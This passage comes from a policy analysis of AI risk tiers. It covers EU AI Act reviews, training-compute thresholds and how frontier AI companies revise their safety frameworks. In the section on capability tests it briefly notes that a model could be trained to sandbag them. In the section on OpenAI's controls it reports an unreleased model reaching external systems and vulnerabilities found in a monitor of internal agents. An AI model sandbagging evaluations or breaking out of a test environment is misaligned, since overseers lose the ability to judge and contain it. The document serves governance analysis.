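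The case for narrowing "safety component" was weaker. Nobody had yet had to comply with the high-risk duties for products, so there was no record of companies wrongly placing harmless systems in the tier. The Commission had given the same lack of experience as a reason not to add uses to Annex III. Parliament and the Council could partly answer this objection, because readers can recognize a vague definition before the law applies. Still, evidence of costs tends to arrive before evidence of harm, because companies can estimate their costs as soon as they read a new law, while harm may take years to emerge. A regulator that revises its tiers before the duties start will therefore hear better arguments for lighter duties than for stricter ones.

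### Why the evidence will stay thin

The Commission said it could judge the high-risk list better once it had practical experience of the rules. Much of that experience should come from providers, who must monitor their systems after sale and report serious incidents. Until those duties start, reviewers must rely on news reports and opinions. With so little evidence, the Commission leaves the list unchanged, and it learns no more about uses that aren't on it.

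Emotion recognition in migration is the clearest example. Several respondents wanted a ban because they thought the duties for high-risk systems would not protect migrants well enough. The Commission declined because it had no empirical evidence that those duties were insufficient. No such evidence could exist yet, since no provider had been required to comply with them.

The postponement makes this problem last longer. Yearly reviews fall due around each August, when the reviewers will have had this much experience of the Annex III duties:

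| Review due | Time since the duties began |
|---|---|
| August 2026 | Not yet begun |
| August 2027 | Not yet begun |
| August 2028 | 8 months |
| August 2029 | 20 months |

Even this is optimistic, because the first review covered incidents only up to almost a year before the Commission published it. With the same gap, a review published in August 2028 would use data only up to August 2027, before the duties began. The Commission must also report on its use of delegated powers by about November 2028. Parliament and the Council will then decide whether to let those powers continue, and they may have almost no record of how the high-risk tier works.

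Many high-risk systems will also be exempt from the duties after 2027. If a provider lawfully sells even one copy of a system before the duties begin, that design stays exempt until the provider changes it significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they haven't changed. Frequent updates will probably bring many other products under the rules sooner, but a company with a stable recruitment tool has a reason not to redesign it, much as makers of pre-1976 medical devices had a reason to wait. The later start date gives companies 16 more months to sell systems that qualify for this exemption.

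The bans should produce evidence sooner, because authorities could start enforcing most of them in August 2026. The Commission wrote that it could evaluate the bans more fully once they had applied for at least a year. They had applied for 15 months when it published this, but without enforcement that period had produced little evidence. The Commission also hopes to get evidence from regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under an authority's supervision. The Omnibus gives member states until August 2027 to have a sandbox running.

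The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list without proof of injury. Article 7 lets it consider how widely people are likely to use a system, how much harm it could do, and whether it has raised "significant concerns" about likely harm. Documented allegations can count as evidence. In its review, however, the Commission asks for a "demonstrable and comparable" risk and says that public concern is not enough. Some threshold of this kind is sensible, because otherwise any alarming news story could expand the list. But it is difficult to compare a new use's risk with that of the listed uses when nobody has measured either. Legislators chose the listed uses in 2024 largely by judgement, so the Commission is asking for firmer evidence on a new use than it has for many of the old ones.

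The Commission could improve that evidence before December 2027. Member states and national authorities must give it information for its reviews on request, and it has said it will coordinate monitoring of the uses it flagged. The next assessment was due in 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published it by early December.

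## Revising training-compute thresholds

The AI Act classifies most AI systems using lists, but it classifies the largest models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. Under Article 51, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, to train it. California, New York and South Korea also use training computation but set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP.

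### Why lawmakers chose compute

A model's abilities would be a better guide to its risk, but they often become clear only after people start using it. Developers know roughly how much compute a model will need before they train it, because they have to reserve the chips. *Recital 111* (AI Act Service Desk), which gives the lawmakers' explanation, calls compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and describes the threshold as an initial one. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is currently the most suitable measure for finding models that deserve further scrutiny.

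Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) add two practical advantages in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*. Outsiders can check compute from records of hardware use without seeing a company's trade secrets. More compute also costs more, so a threshold mostly spares small developers, although 10^25 FLOP costs only about $7 million.

Training compute predicts a model's average performance over many tasks much better than its performance on any one of them. This is a weakness in compute thresholds, because a regulator worried about biological weapons cares about a few particular skills.

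### How to estimate it

For most language models, a simple formula is enough:

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. *D* is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

| Model | *N* | *D* | 6*ND* |
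|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 72.7 billion | 18 trillion | 7.9 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |

The Qwen model is just below the EU threshold, and the Llama model is at almost four times the threshold. The formula leaves out some of the computation needed to process long texts, but a more detailed count for the Llama model comes to 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% more. For models that use only part of their network for each token, *N* should include only the active parameters.

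A developer can also calculate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it achieves. Meta trained its model on 16,384 chips, each with a peak speed of almost 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, training would have taken about 68 days. Erben and colleagues prefer this method for regulation because it works for any training technique and reveals less about the model.

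Both methods give approximations, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow an error of 30%. For the Qwen model, that means a range from 5.5 × 10^24 to 1.03 × 10^25, the top of which is just over the threshold. Outsiders' estimates can be much further off. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, tested a way of inferring compute from benchmark scores. The method gave an estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 for the same Qwen model, and was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

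The choice of what to count can matter more than these errors. The Commission counts the compute a developer uses to generate private training data, including data the developer discards, but not the compute used to train a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns, a technique called distillation. A small model can therefore gain much of a larger model's ability without having the larger model's training compute added to its total.

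The Joint Research Centre study would count less compute than the Commission's guidelines do. It would exclude the compute used to generate reusable training data, because that data can help train many models. If a developer combined several trained models into one, the study would count only the largest. Ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would then count as 10^25 in total, but as 10^26 under the Commission's guidelines. The Commission could therefore move many models across the threshold by rewriting its guidelines, without changing the threshold itself.

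### Larger training runs argue for a higher line

The training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. When lawmakers settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2023, it was close to the compute used in the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 46 times the threshold.

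By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 models above the threshold and 22 more that might be above it. Of the 25 models among the 33 with numerical compute estimates, nine used less than twice the threshold, and only two used more than 10^26 FLOP. The tier thus already included many models well behind the leaders. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would pass the threshold in the coming months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above it by the end of 2028.

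A regulator with a fixed staff can examine each of 15 models closely but not each of 300. The developers of the weaker models also have to pay for evaluations and security that may prevent little harm. Both are good reasons to raise the threshold, but a single increase would not help for long. If the largest training runs keep growing 4.6-fold a year, raising the threshold to 10^26 would offset only about 18 months of growth. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

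Those projections assume that growth continues. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports in late 2024 that larger training runs were bringing smaller returns, and the disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a few months later. It argues, however, that the race to scale up is not over. If growth slowed, each increase in the threshold would last longer.

### Better algorithms argue for a lower line

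Developers also learn to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose that they need three times less every year. A capability that took 10^25 FLOP when lawmakers set the line would then need:

| Years later | Compute for the same capability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^23 |

After two years, a model just under the threshold would be as capable as one trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. After four years, reaching the threshold's original capability level would take barely more than 10^23 FLOP, the amount the Commission uses as a rough test for whether a model counts as general-purpose.

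A threefold annual gain is close to several published estimates. From 231 language models, Epoch AI calculated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, estimates a gain of about three times a year by dividing the fall in the price of using open models by the fall in the price of hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a review revised in February 2026, lists these alongside a guess of about four times by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the first estimate is about the compute needed to train a model and the second is about the price of running one.

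The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, published a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The paper tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given benchmark score.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Time for needed compute to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2.8 times | 2.2 years |
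| *The Price of Progress* | 3 times | 2.1 years |
| Amodei | 4 times | 1.7 years |
| MIRI | 60 times | 7 months |

A regulator who wants to know when a model trained with less compute will match today's best should care most about this last kind of estimate. But the figure of 60 depends on subjective weights for different levels of capability. In a later review, Epoch AI concluded that the gain is several-fold a year and possibly tenfold or more, and that relaxing some assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also suspects that better training data accounts for most of the progress. It is hard to lower a threshold by formula when the right rate is uncertain by a factor of several.

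After two years, a threshold that rose 4.5-fold a year to track the largest training runs would stand at 2 × 10^26. One that fell threefold a year to track a fixed capability would stand at 1.1 × 10^24, about 180 times lower. A regulator therefore has to decide what the tier is for before updating the number.

The AI Act mostly supports raising the threshold. It ties systemic risk to capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, and the Commission reads this as a standard that changes as the field advances. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become harmless when a better model comes out. Erben and colleagues answer that society may build defences in the meantime, and that lowering the threshold would bring in a large number of old models. They would rather use other powers to deal with the few smaller models that are dangerous. That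 seems reasonable, provided the Commission looks for such models below the threshold.

### Compute spent after training

The estimates above mostly concern pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers now use more compute in later stages of training than they used to. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model for post-training to improve its reasoning. The Commission counts later training by the original developer towards the model's total, even after release, so a model can cross the threshold long after its launch.

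According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, if another company does the later training, it generally counts as the provider of a new model only when it uses more than a third of the original compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that limit would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Post-training on the scale of R1's uses only a quarter as much compute as the training before it, so an outside company could improve a model as much as DeepSeek did and stay under the limit.

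The threshold also leaves out the compute people use to run a model. With more of it, a model can reason for longer, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 10% of the time and the user can recognise a correct solution. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, with no change in training compute. Erben and colleagues consider this outside the scope of a threshold aimed at developers, because it happens after training and is often controlled by someone else. That is a fair account of a training threshold's limits, but it means that two models with the same training compute may pose very different risks.

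### How a model enters and leaves the EU tier

Articles 51 and 52 give the European Commission several ways to correct cases where the compute threshold misclassifies a model. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. Since developers plan their compute in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate it before the main training run and to notify then if the estimate is above the threshold.

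The provider can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It has the burden of proof, as a company does when it asks FDA to move a device out of class III. Benchmark results, or forecasts of them, can help show that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider cannot rely on safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks that need continuing work to control. The systemic-risk duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the model leaves the tier, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

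The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria include the training data, the number of users, how autonomously the model can act and which tools it can use. The provider's duties start when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months the provider can ask for a reassessment, but it must give detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission refuses, the provider can ask again after another six months.

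Only providers of designated models have this right to a reassessment. A provider whose model entered the tier by passing 10^25 FLOP has to argue that the model doesn't belong there when it notifies the Commission, while the model is new and probably at its strongest relative to others. Article 52 has no matching procedure for three years later, when dozens of better models may be on sale. Most ageing models will therefore stay in the tier until the Commission raises the threshold.

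### The advice and the Commission's response

Article 51 requires the Commission to update the thresholds by delegated act when this is necessary for them to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can add benchmarks and other indicators in the same way. The Act does not set a date for updates, so the Commission decides when one is necessary.

In October 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre released six external studies on classifying general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025). The studies, which do not represent the Commission's position, cover compute, capabilities, modified models, safety benchmarks and the number of people a model reaches. In the compute study, Erben and colleagues advised raising the threshold to 10^26, so that it would cover roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and reviewing it twice a year. Each new threshold would then have to allow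 for training compute to roughly double before the next review.

The advice may already be out of date by its own standard. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by January 2027, and if that is right, the higher threshold would also capture more than 20. The proposal to review the threshold regularly has held up better.

The Commission planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025, according to Bertuzzi. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarised an internal note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The note ranked the criteria for systemic risk lower, although better criteria would help the Commission judge smaller models. By April, the Commission had not committed to a new threshold, despite calls from experts and governments. The AI Act Service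 Desk's *Article 51*, which shows the law as of July 27, 2026, still lists the threshold as 10^25. The Commission does not appear to have changed it by early December.

The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models in August 2026 and began enforcing a threshold that its own outside experts thought too low. Waiting to revise the threshold has some benefit, since companies can plan around a stable rule and the rate of progress is hard to measure. But a training run takes only a few months, and the number of models above the threshold keeps growing while the Commission waits.

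### The 10^26 lines elsewhere

| Law | Threshold | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 10^26 | The state legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | The state legislature |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 | The government, by presidential decree |

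California's Department of Technology must assess every year whether the law's definitions still fit the technology, with the first assessment due by January 1, 2027. It can only make recommendations, which lawmakers could ignore, though they would have to do so in public. New York also has its threshold in the statute. South Korea's legislature left the threshold to a decree, which the government can amend without a new law. That is probably the fastest of the four procedures, and it also gives the legislature the least say.

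Of the 25 models from 2025 for which Epoch AI had a numerical estimate of training compute, 23 were above the EU threshold but below 10^26, so the higher threshold would have excluded them. Neither number has a clear scientific basis, as the researcher Sara Hooker argued in a critique of compute thresholds. In their response to Hooker, Erben and colleagues agree that regulators should explain their reasoning and say how the number might change.

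The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered some models distilled from a frontier model, if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million. Such a rule closes part of the gap in the EU's count, but only for developers who spend more than that.

### Alternatives to a fixed number

A threshold could follow the frontier automatically. Erben and colleagues discuss setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run, so that the regulator would not have to legislate each time. In mid-2025, the largest run on Epoch AI's list was Grok-3, which would have put the threshold at 4.6 × 10^25 and six of the 25 models with numerical estimates in the tier. Without Grok-3, the largest would have been Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a rough estimate of 1.5 × 10^26. The threshold would then have been 1.5 × 10^25, with 18 models above it. One company's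 training run, or its decision to disclose one, could therefore determine the tier of a dozen of its competitors' models. A threshold based on the trend across several leading models would be steadier, but it would still miss models that reach a dangerous capability with less compute.

Capability tests measure what concerns regulators more directly than training compute does. They would catch a small but capable model and release a large but weak one. But nobody can test a model before it is trained, and scores can change with the wording of a question. A developer could also train a model to do badly on purpose (sandbagging) or submit a different version from the one it sells. Using several tests together would reduce some of these problems. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) examines safety tests for the Joint Research Centre. For now, tests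 seem better suited to correcting a compute threshold than to replacing it, because compute can alert the regulator before there is a model to test.

The number of users matters most for harms that grow with use. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another of the six studies, gives the example of bias, which becomes a risk to society when very many people rely on the same model. The AI Act already gives the number of users a small role. When the Commission considers designating a model, it presumes a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. But a regulator can count users only after release, and one malicious user may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

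A law can also attach duties to the company instead of the model. California does this in part by reserving its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and New York's governor agreed to a similar limit when signing the RAISE Act. A company's size changes more slowly than its models do. Company-wide duties can also cover models used only internally, and systems whose abilities come from several models working together, where the training compute of any one model is a poor guide to what the system can do. But revenue shows only whether a company can pay for safeguards, so a small company with an efficient and dangerous model would escape the heaviest duties. Such a company becomes more likely as the compute needed for a given capability falls.

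## How AI companies revise their capability thresholds

AI companies already use capability tests to sort their own models under their frontier safety frameworks. The company that writes a framework also runs or commissions the tests, judges the results and can change the threshold afterwards. American medical device makers have no comparable power over how their devices are classified.

### From a threshold to a safeguard

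One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, concerns known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic's experts test the model and write a risk assessment. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.

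At that threshold, Anthropic applies safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They include filters that block dangerous requests and answers, controls on which users may bypass them, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model.

Anthropic states its capability thresholds in words and does not specify in advance which tests determine whether a model has reached one. It dropped prespecified tests in October 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. That probably makes the tests better, but nobody outside the company can say ahead of time which result would move a model to a higher tier. FDA's scoring formula of the 1990s had gaps, but it did have a published cutoff.

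OpenAI follows a similar sequence. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee can overrule the decision. Google DeepMind runs early-warning evaluations, which are meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical capability level. In September 2025 it described a further, broader assessment that ends in an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

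### Who may rewrite the thresholds

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes and the board approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, but does not need its agreement. The trust has more say over external reviews, because it approves the choice of reviewers and can demand a review. But the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share-sale documents as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

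OpenAI's leadership and Google DeepMind's internal governance bodies likewise control their companies' frameworks. No outsider has to approve a change at any of the three companies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of company policies, counts 12 policies that explain how the company will update them and eight that set conditions for halting development.

California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish their frameworks and any material changes to them within 30 days of the change, along with a justification. The law does not require the changes to be improvements. Anthropic has also promised to publish each new version of its framework by the day it takes effect, with a record of what changed.

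Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers released models and any internal ones that pose significantly more risk from misbehaviour or automated research than those in earlier reports. The company may remove material for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons, but since July 2026 it has had to disclose each removal. At least 200 employees must receive the full text, whereas before July all staff with ordinary clearance were supposed to receive it.

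Anyone checking whether OpenAI has changed a threshold now has to read two documents. The older *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own approach, and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how its practices align with California and EU law. OpenAI notes that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

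### How Claude Opus 4 moved up

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. The company had ruled out that any earlier model had reached the weapons threshold. It concluded that it could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, though it had not determined that the model had reached the threshold.

Part of the evidence came from a trial in which people without expert training drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic reported that those who used Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. The result made it hard to argue that the model was safe, but the groups were small and a written plan is far short of a weapon, so the trial did not show that the model was dangerous.

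The second point was enough under Anthropic's policy, which since October 2024 had required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Gaps in the evidence therefore counted against the model, as they do for a class III medical device. Without that rule, the same trial could have supported leaving Opus 4 in its existing tier until someone ran a better trial.

Anthropic called the step provisional and said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if further evaluation showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It did not say when it would decide or what test result would settle the question. Safeguards are hard to relax under such terms, because the company would need strong evidence of low risk, and its quick tests no longer provided any. By July 2026 Anthropic's policy included a promise of protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models at this threshold,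 so the safeguards had in effect become permanent.

On May 14, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee skilled enough to steal the model. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft. This argument has some merit, but the company loosened the tier's requirements in the same month that it first put a model in the tier, and a reader who saw only the announcement that Opus 4 had moved up would not have learned of the change.

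OpenAI took the same precaution two months later. It treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as "High" in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In December 2025 it extended the approach to models it had not yet built. Coulton (2025), in the Bloomberg brief *OpenAI*, reported that the company was planning as though new models could pose a "High" risk, and described safeguards for cybersecurity. Planning this way gives a company time to build defences before the test results arrive. OpenAI had firmer grounds when it later placed Astra at "Critical", because it had test results.

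### Changes to the frameworks themselves

Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Astra all moved across fixed lines. The companies have also moved the lines and changed the duties behind them.

| Date | Change | Kind of revision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic stops treating the ability to replicate autonomously as a trigger for ASL-3 | Line moved | The level first chosen did not need such safeguards |
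| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion | Line removed | Other policies suit the risk better |
| May 2025 | Anthropic narrows ASL-3 security | Duties lightened | Insider theft adds little to the threat |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation | Line added | Models may change beliefs and behaviour at scale |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its unilateral commitment to pause | Duties lightened | A pause by one company might not reduce total risk |
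| April 2026 | Google DeepMind adds tracked levels and raises security for misuse risks | Line added, duties tightened | To catch significant risks earlier |
| July 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its threshold for automated AI research | Line moved | The old wording could cover steady progress |
| November 2026 | OpenAI adds safety cases and reviews between stages | Duties tightened | More capable models need closer control |

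The first entry is a correction. Anthropic had set an early threshold partly as a placeholder while it worked out the threat, then decided that the threshold was too low. It kept the ability as a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing. Another change in 2024 came from practical experience rather than new thinking about risk. Anthropic lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six after finding that the short interval led to rushed work. It disclosed at the same time that it had completed its latest round three days late.

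OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached opposite conclusions about whether their frameworks should cover persuasion. OpenAI wanted to reserve its framework for severe harms that it could measure and that would be sudden or irreversible. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Courtney Radsch, a specialist in technology and human rights, objected in Fortune that persuasion can be extremely dangerous for children or people living under authoritarian governments. Five months later, Google DeepMind created a critical capability level for models that could systematically manipulate people in high-stakes situations.

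Part of the disagreement is about the purpose of a tier. If a tier exists to prevent a single catastrophe, persuasion fits badly, because its harm mostly builds up over many conversations. But a company that stops tracking an ability has less reason to measure it, and so is less likely to notice if stopping was a mistake.

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024 and lists April 17, 2026 as the date of the latest. That update added tracked levels below the critical ones. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the changes, a model that reaches a tracked level gets an assessment and safeguards in proportion to the risk. The update also added security measures against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. Anthropic had excluded much the same insiders from its ASL-3 standard a year earlier, so the two companies' middle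 tiers are not equivalent.

### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this commitment with two lists. The first contains what it plans to do whatever its competitors do, and the second contains what it thinks the whole industry should do but will not promise to do alone.

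Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If careful companies stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones can no longer do useful safety research. Whether that is right depends on two quantities. Suppose that during a pause competitors take over a fraction *d* of the company's work, and that the work is *k* times as risky in their hands. The pause lowers total risk only if

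*d* × *k* < 1.

If competitors are twice as risky and pick up 60% of the work, multiplying the two gives 1.2 and the pause makes things worse, but if they pick up only 30%, the result is 0.6 and the pause helps. The policy contains no estimate of either quantity. Anthropic also acknowledges in it that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so the company reduced its obligations because of a forecast.

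Anthropic retains two commitments to delay. If it has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good. Neither commitment applies in a close race in which some competitors are careless. That case worries most people, and an obvious objection is that a promise to stop is most valuable there.

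Anthropic could answer that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because the board could always have revised it. The policy also allows the company to pause at any time. Unlike earlier versions, it requires both the board and the trust to approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that it adds little to the risk others already create. This constrains use of the argument, though it affects who must approve the decision more than what the decision will be.

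OpenAI had allowed for the same argument in April 2025, when it said it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must disclose the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

### OpenAI's new controls in November 2026

OpenAI made its latest changes after failures in its own laboratories. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards.

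*Managing frontier AI risk* set out new rules in November. Teams must now write safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough, and a model must be reviewed before it moves from research to use by staff and again before release. These rules change teams' duties and tie some of them to a stage in the model's life as well as to a capability level, which makes sense when damage can happen before anyone has decided what level a model has reached.

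Such a rule is harder to carry out than to write. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to a separate report of a three-week exercise inside OpenAI. In that exercise, METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored OpenAI's internal AI agents up to July 21. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this.

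### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic has had the most trouble with its threshold for AI that does AI research. The danger is that models could help produce successors faster than anyone can test them. In March 2025 the company split the threshold into two levels, one for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher and one for a model that could dramatically accelerate progress. By February 2026 it found the lower level hard to apply. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that such findings relied on more subjective judgement than it would like.

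The rewrite that month kept a single threshold, which a model would meet if AI compressed two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI improves or doubling the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic chose the first meaning and described the change as mostly a clarification.

The choice makes a large difference. In the policy's own example, a company's training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Fitting two such years of progress into one would mean a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. If compute still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times more efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3).

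Researchers also need computers for their experiments, so making them faster does not speed up algorithms in proportion. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and experimental compute matter equally. Algorithmic progress then grows with the square root of labour:

speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour speed-up).

To triple the speed, researchers must be 9 times as productive. Doubling their productivity would multiply the speed by only about 1.4 (√2) and raise overall progress by about 20%. The reading Anthropic chose is therefore far more demanding than the one it rejected. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, estimates that a speed-up of 4 to 9 times is needed to begin doubling overall progress.

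In July Anthropic changed the threshold again. It asked what would happen if progress stayed constant or slowed, but AI tools were the only thing keeping it from slowing much more. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the line was supposed to mark the start of runaway self-improvement. Under the current text the company meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if two conditions hold:

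- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without that help.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Each edit addressed a real ambiguity, but the April and July edits both ruled out a reading under which Anthropic would have reached the threshold sooner. A regulator would be right to be suspicious of that pattern, though less so because Anthropic announced four months after the July edit that it had met the threshold anyway.

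### What METR found in November

METR, an outside reviewer, had already judged in May 2026 that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the automated research threshold (METR, 2026). The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models, and METR thought the sample too small and the questions too coarse to show much about risk.

Anthropic then gave METR far more access. Between August 12 and October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company, Bot Mutiny reports. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period.

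The results appeared on November 5 in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main public evidence is a composite benchmark score, which for Anthropic had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Way of estimating the speed-up | Result |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
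| Range under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Using models from all developers | 1.4 times |

These figures put Anthropic almost exactly at its threshold. If the confidence interval is read loosely as a probability distribution, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is between about 40% and 56%, depending on where the distribution is centred. Anthropic's threshold refers to its fastest sustained progress before AI helped much, and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the company had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. The same progress would look less dramatic if measured against a faster period.

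METR also considered evidence other than the benchmark. It judged that AI probably accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. The policy requires only that a substantial AI contribution be plausible, so the share due to AI is unlikely to keep Anthropic below the threshold. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

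More strikingly, employees said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The reported speedup is roughly what Cotra's model would predict after several months of doubled progress, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and a faster researcher may still have to wait weeks for a training run.

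### The redactions

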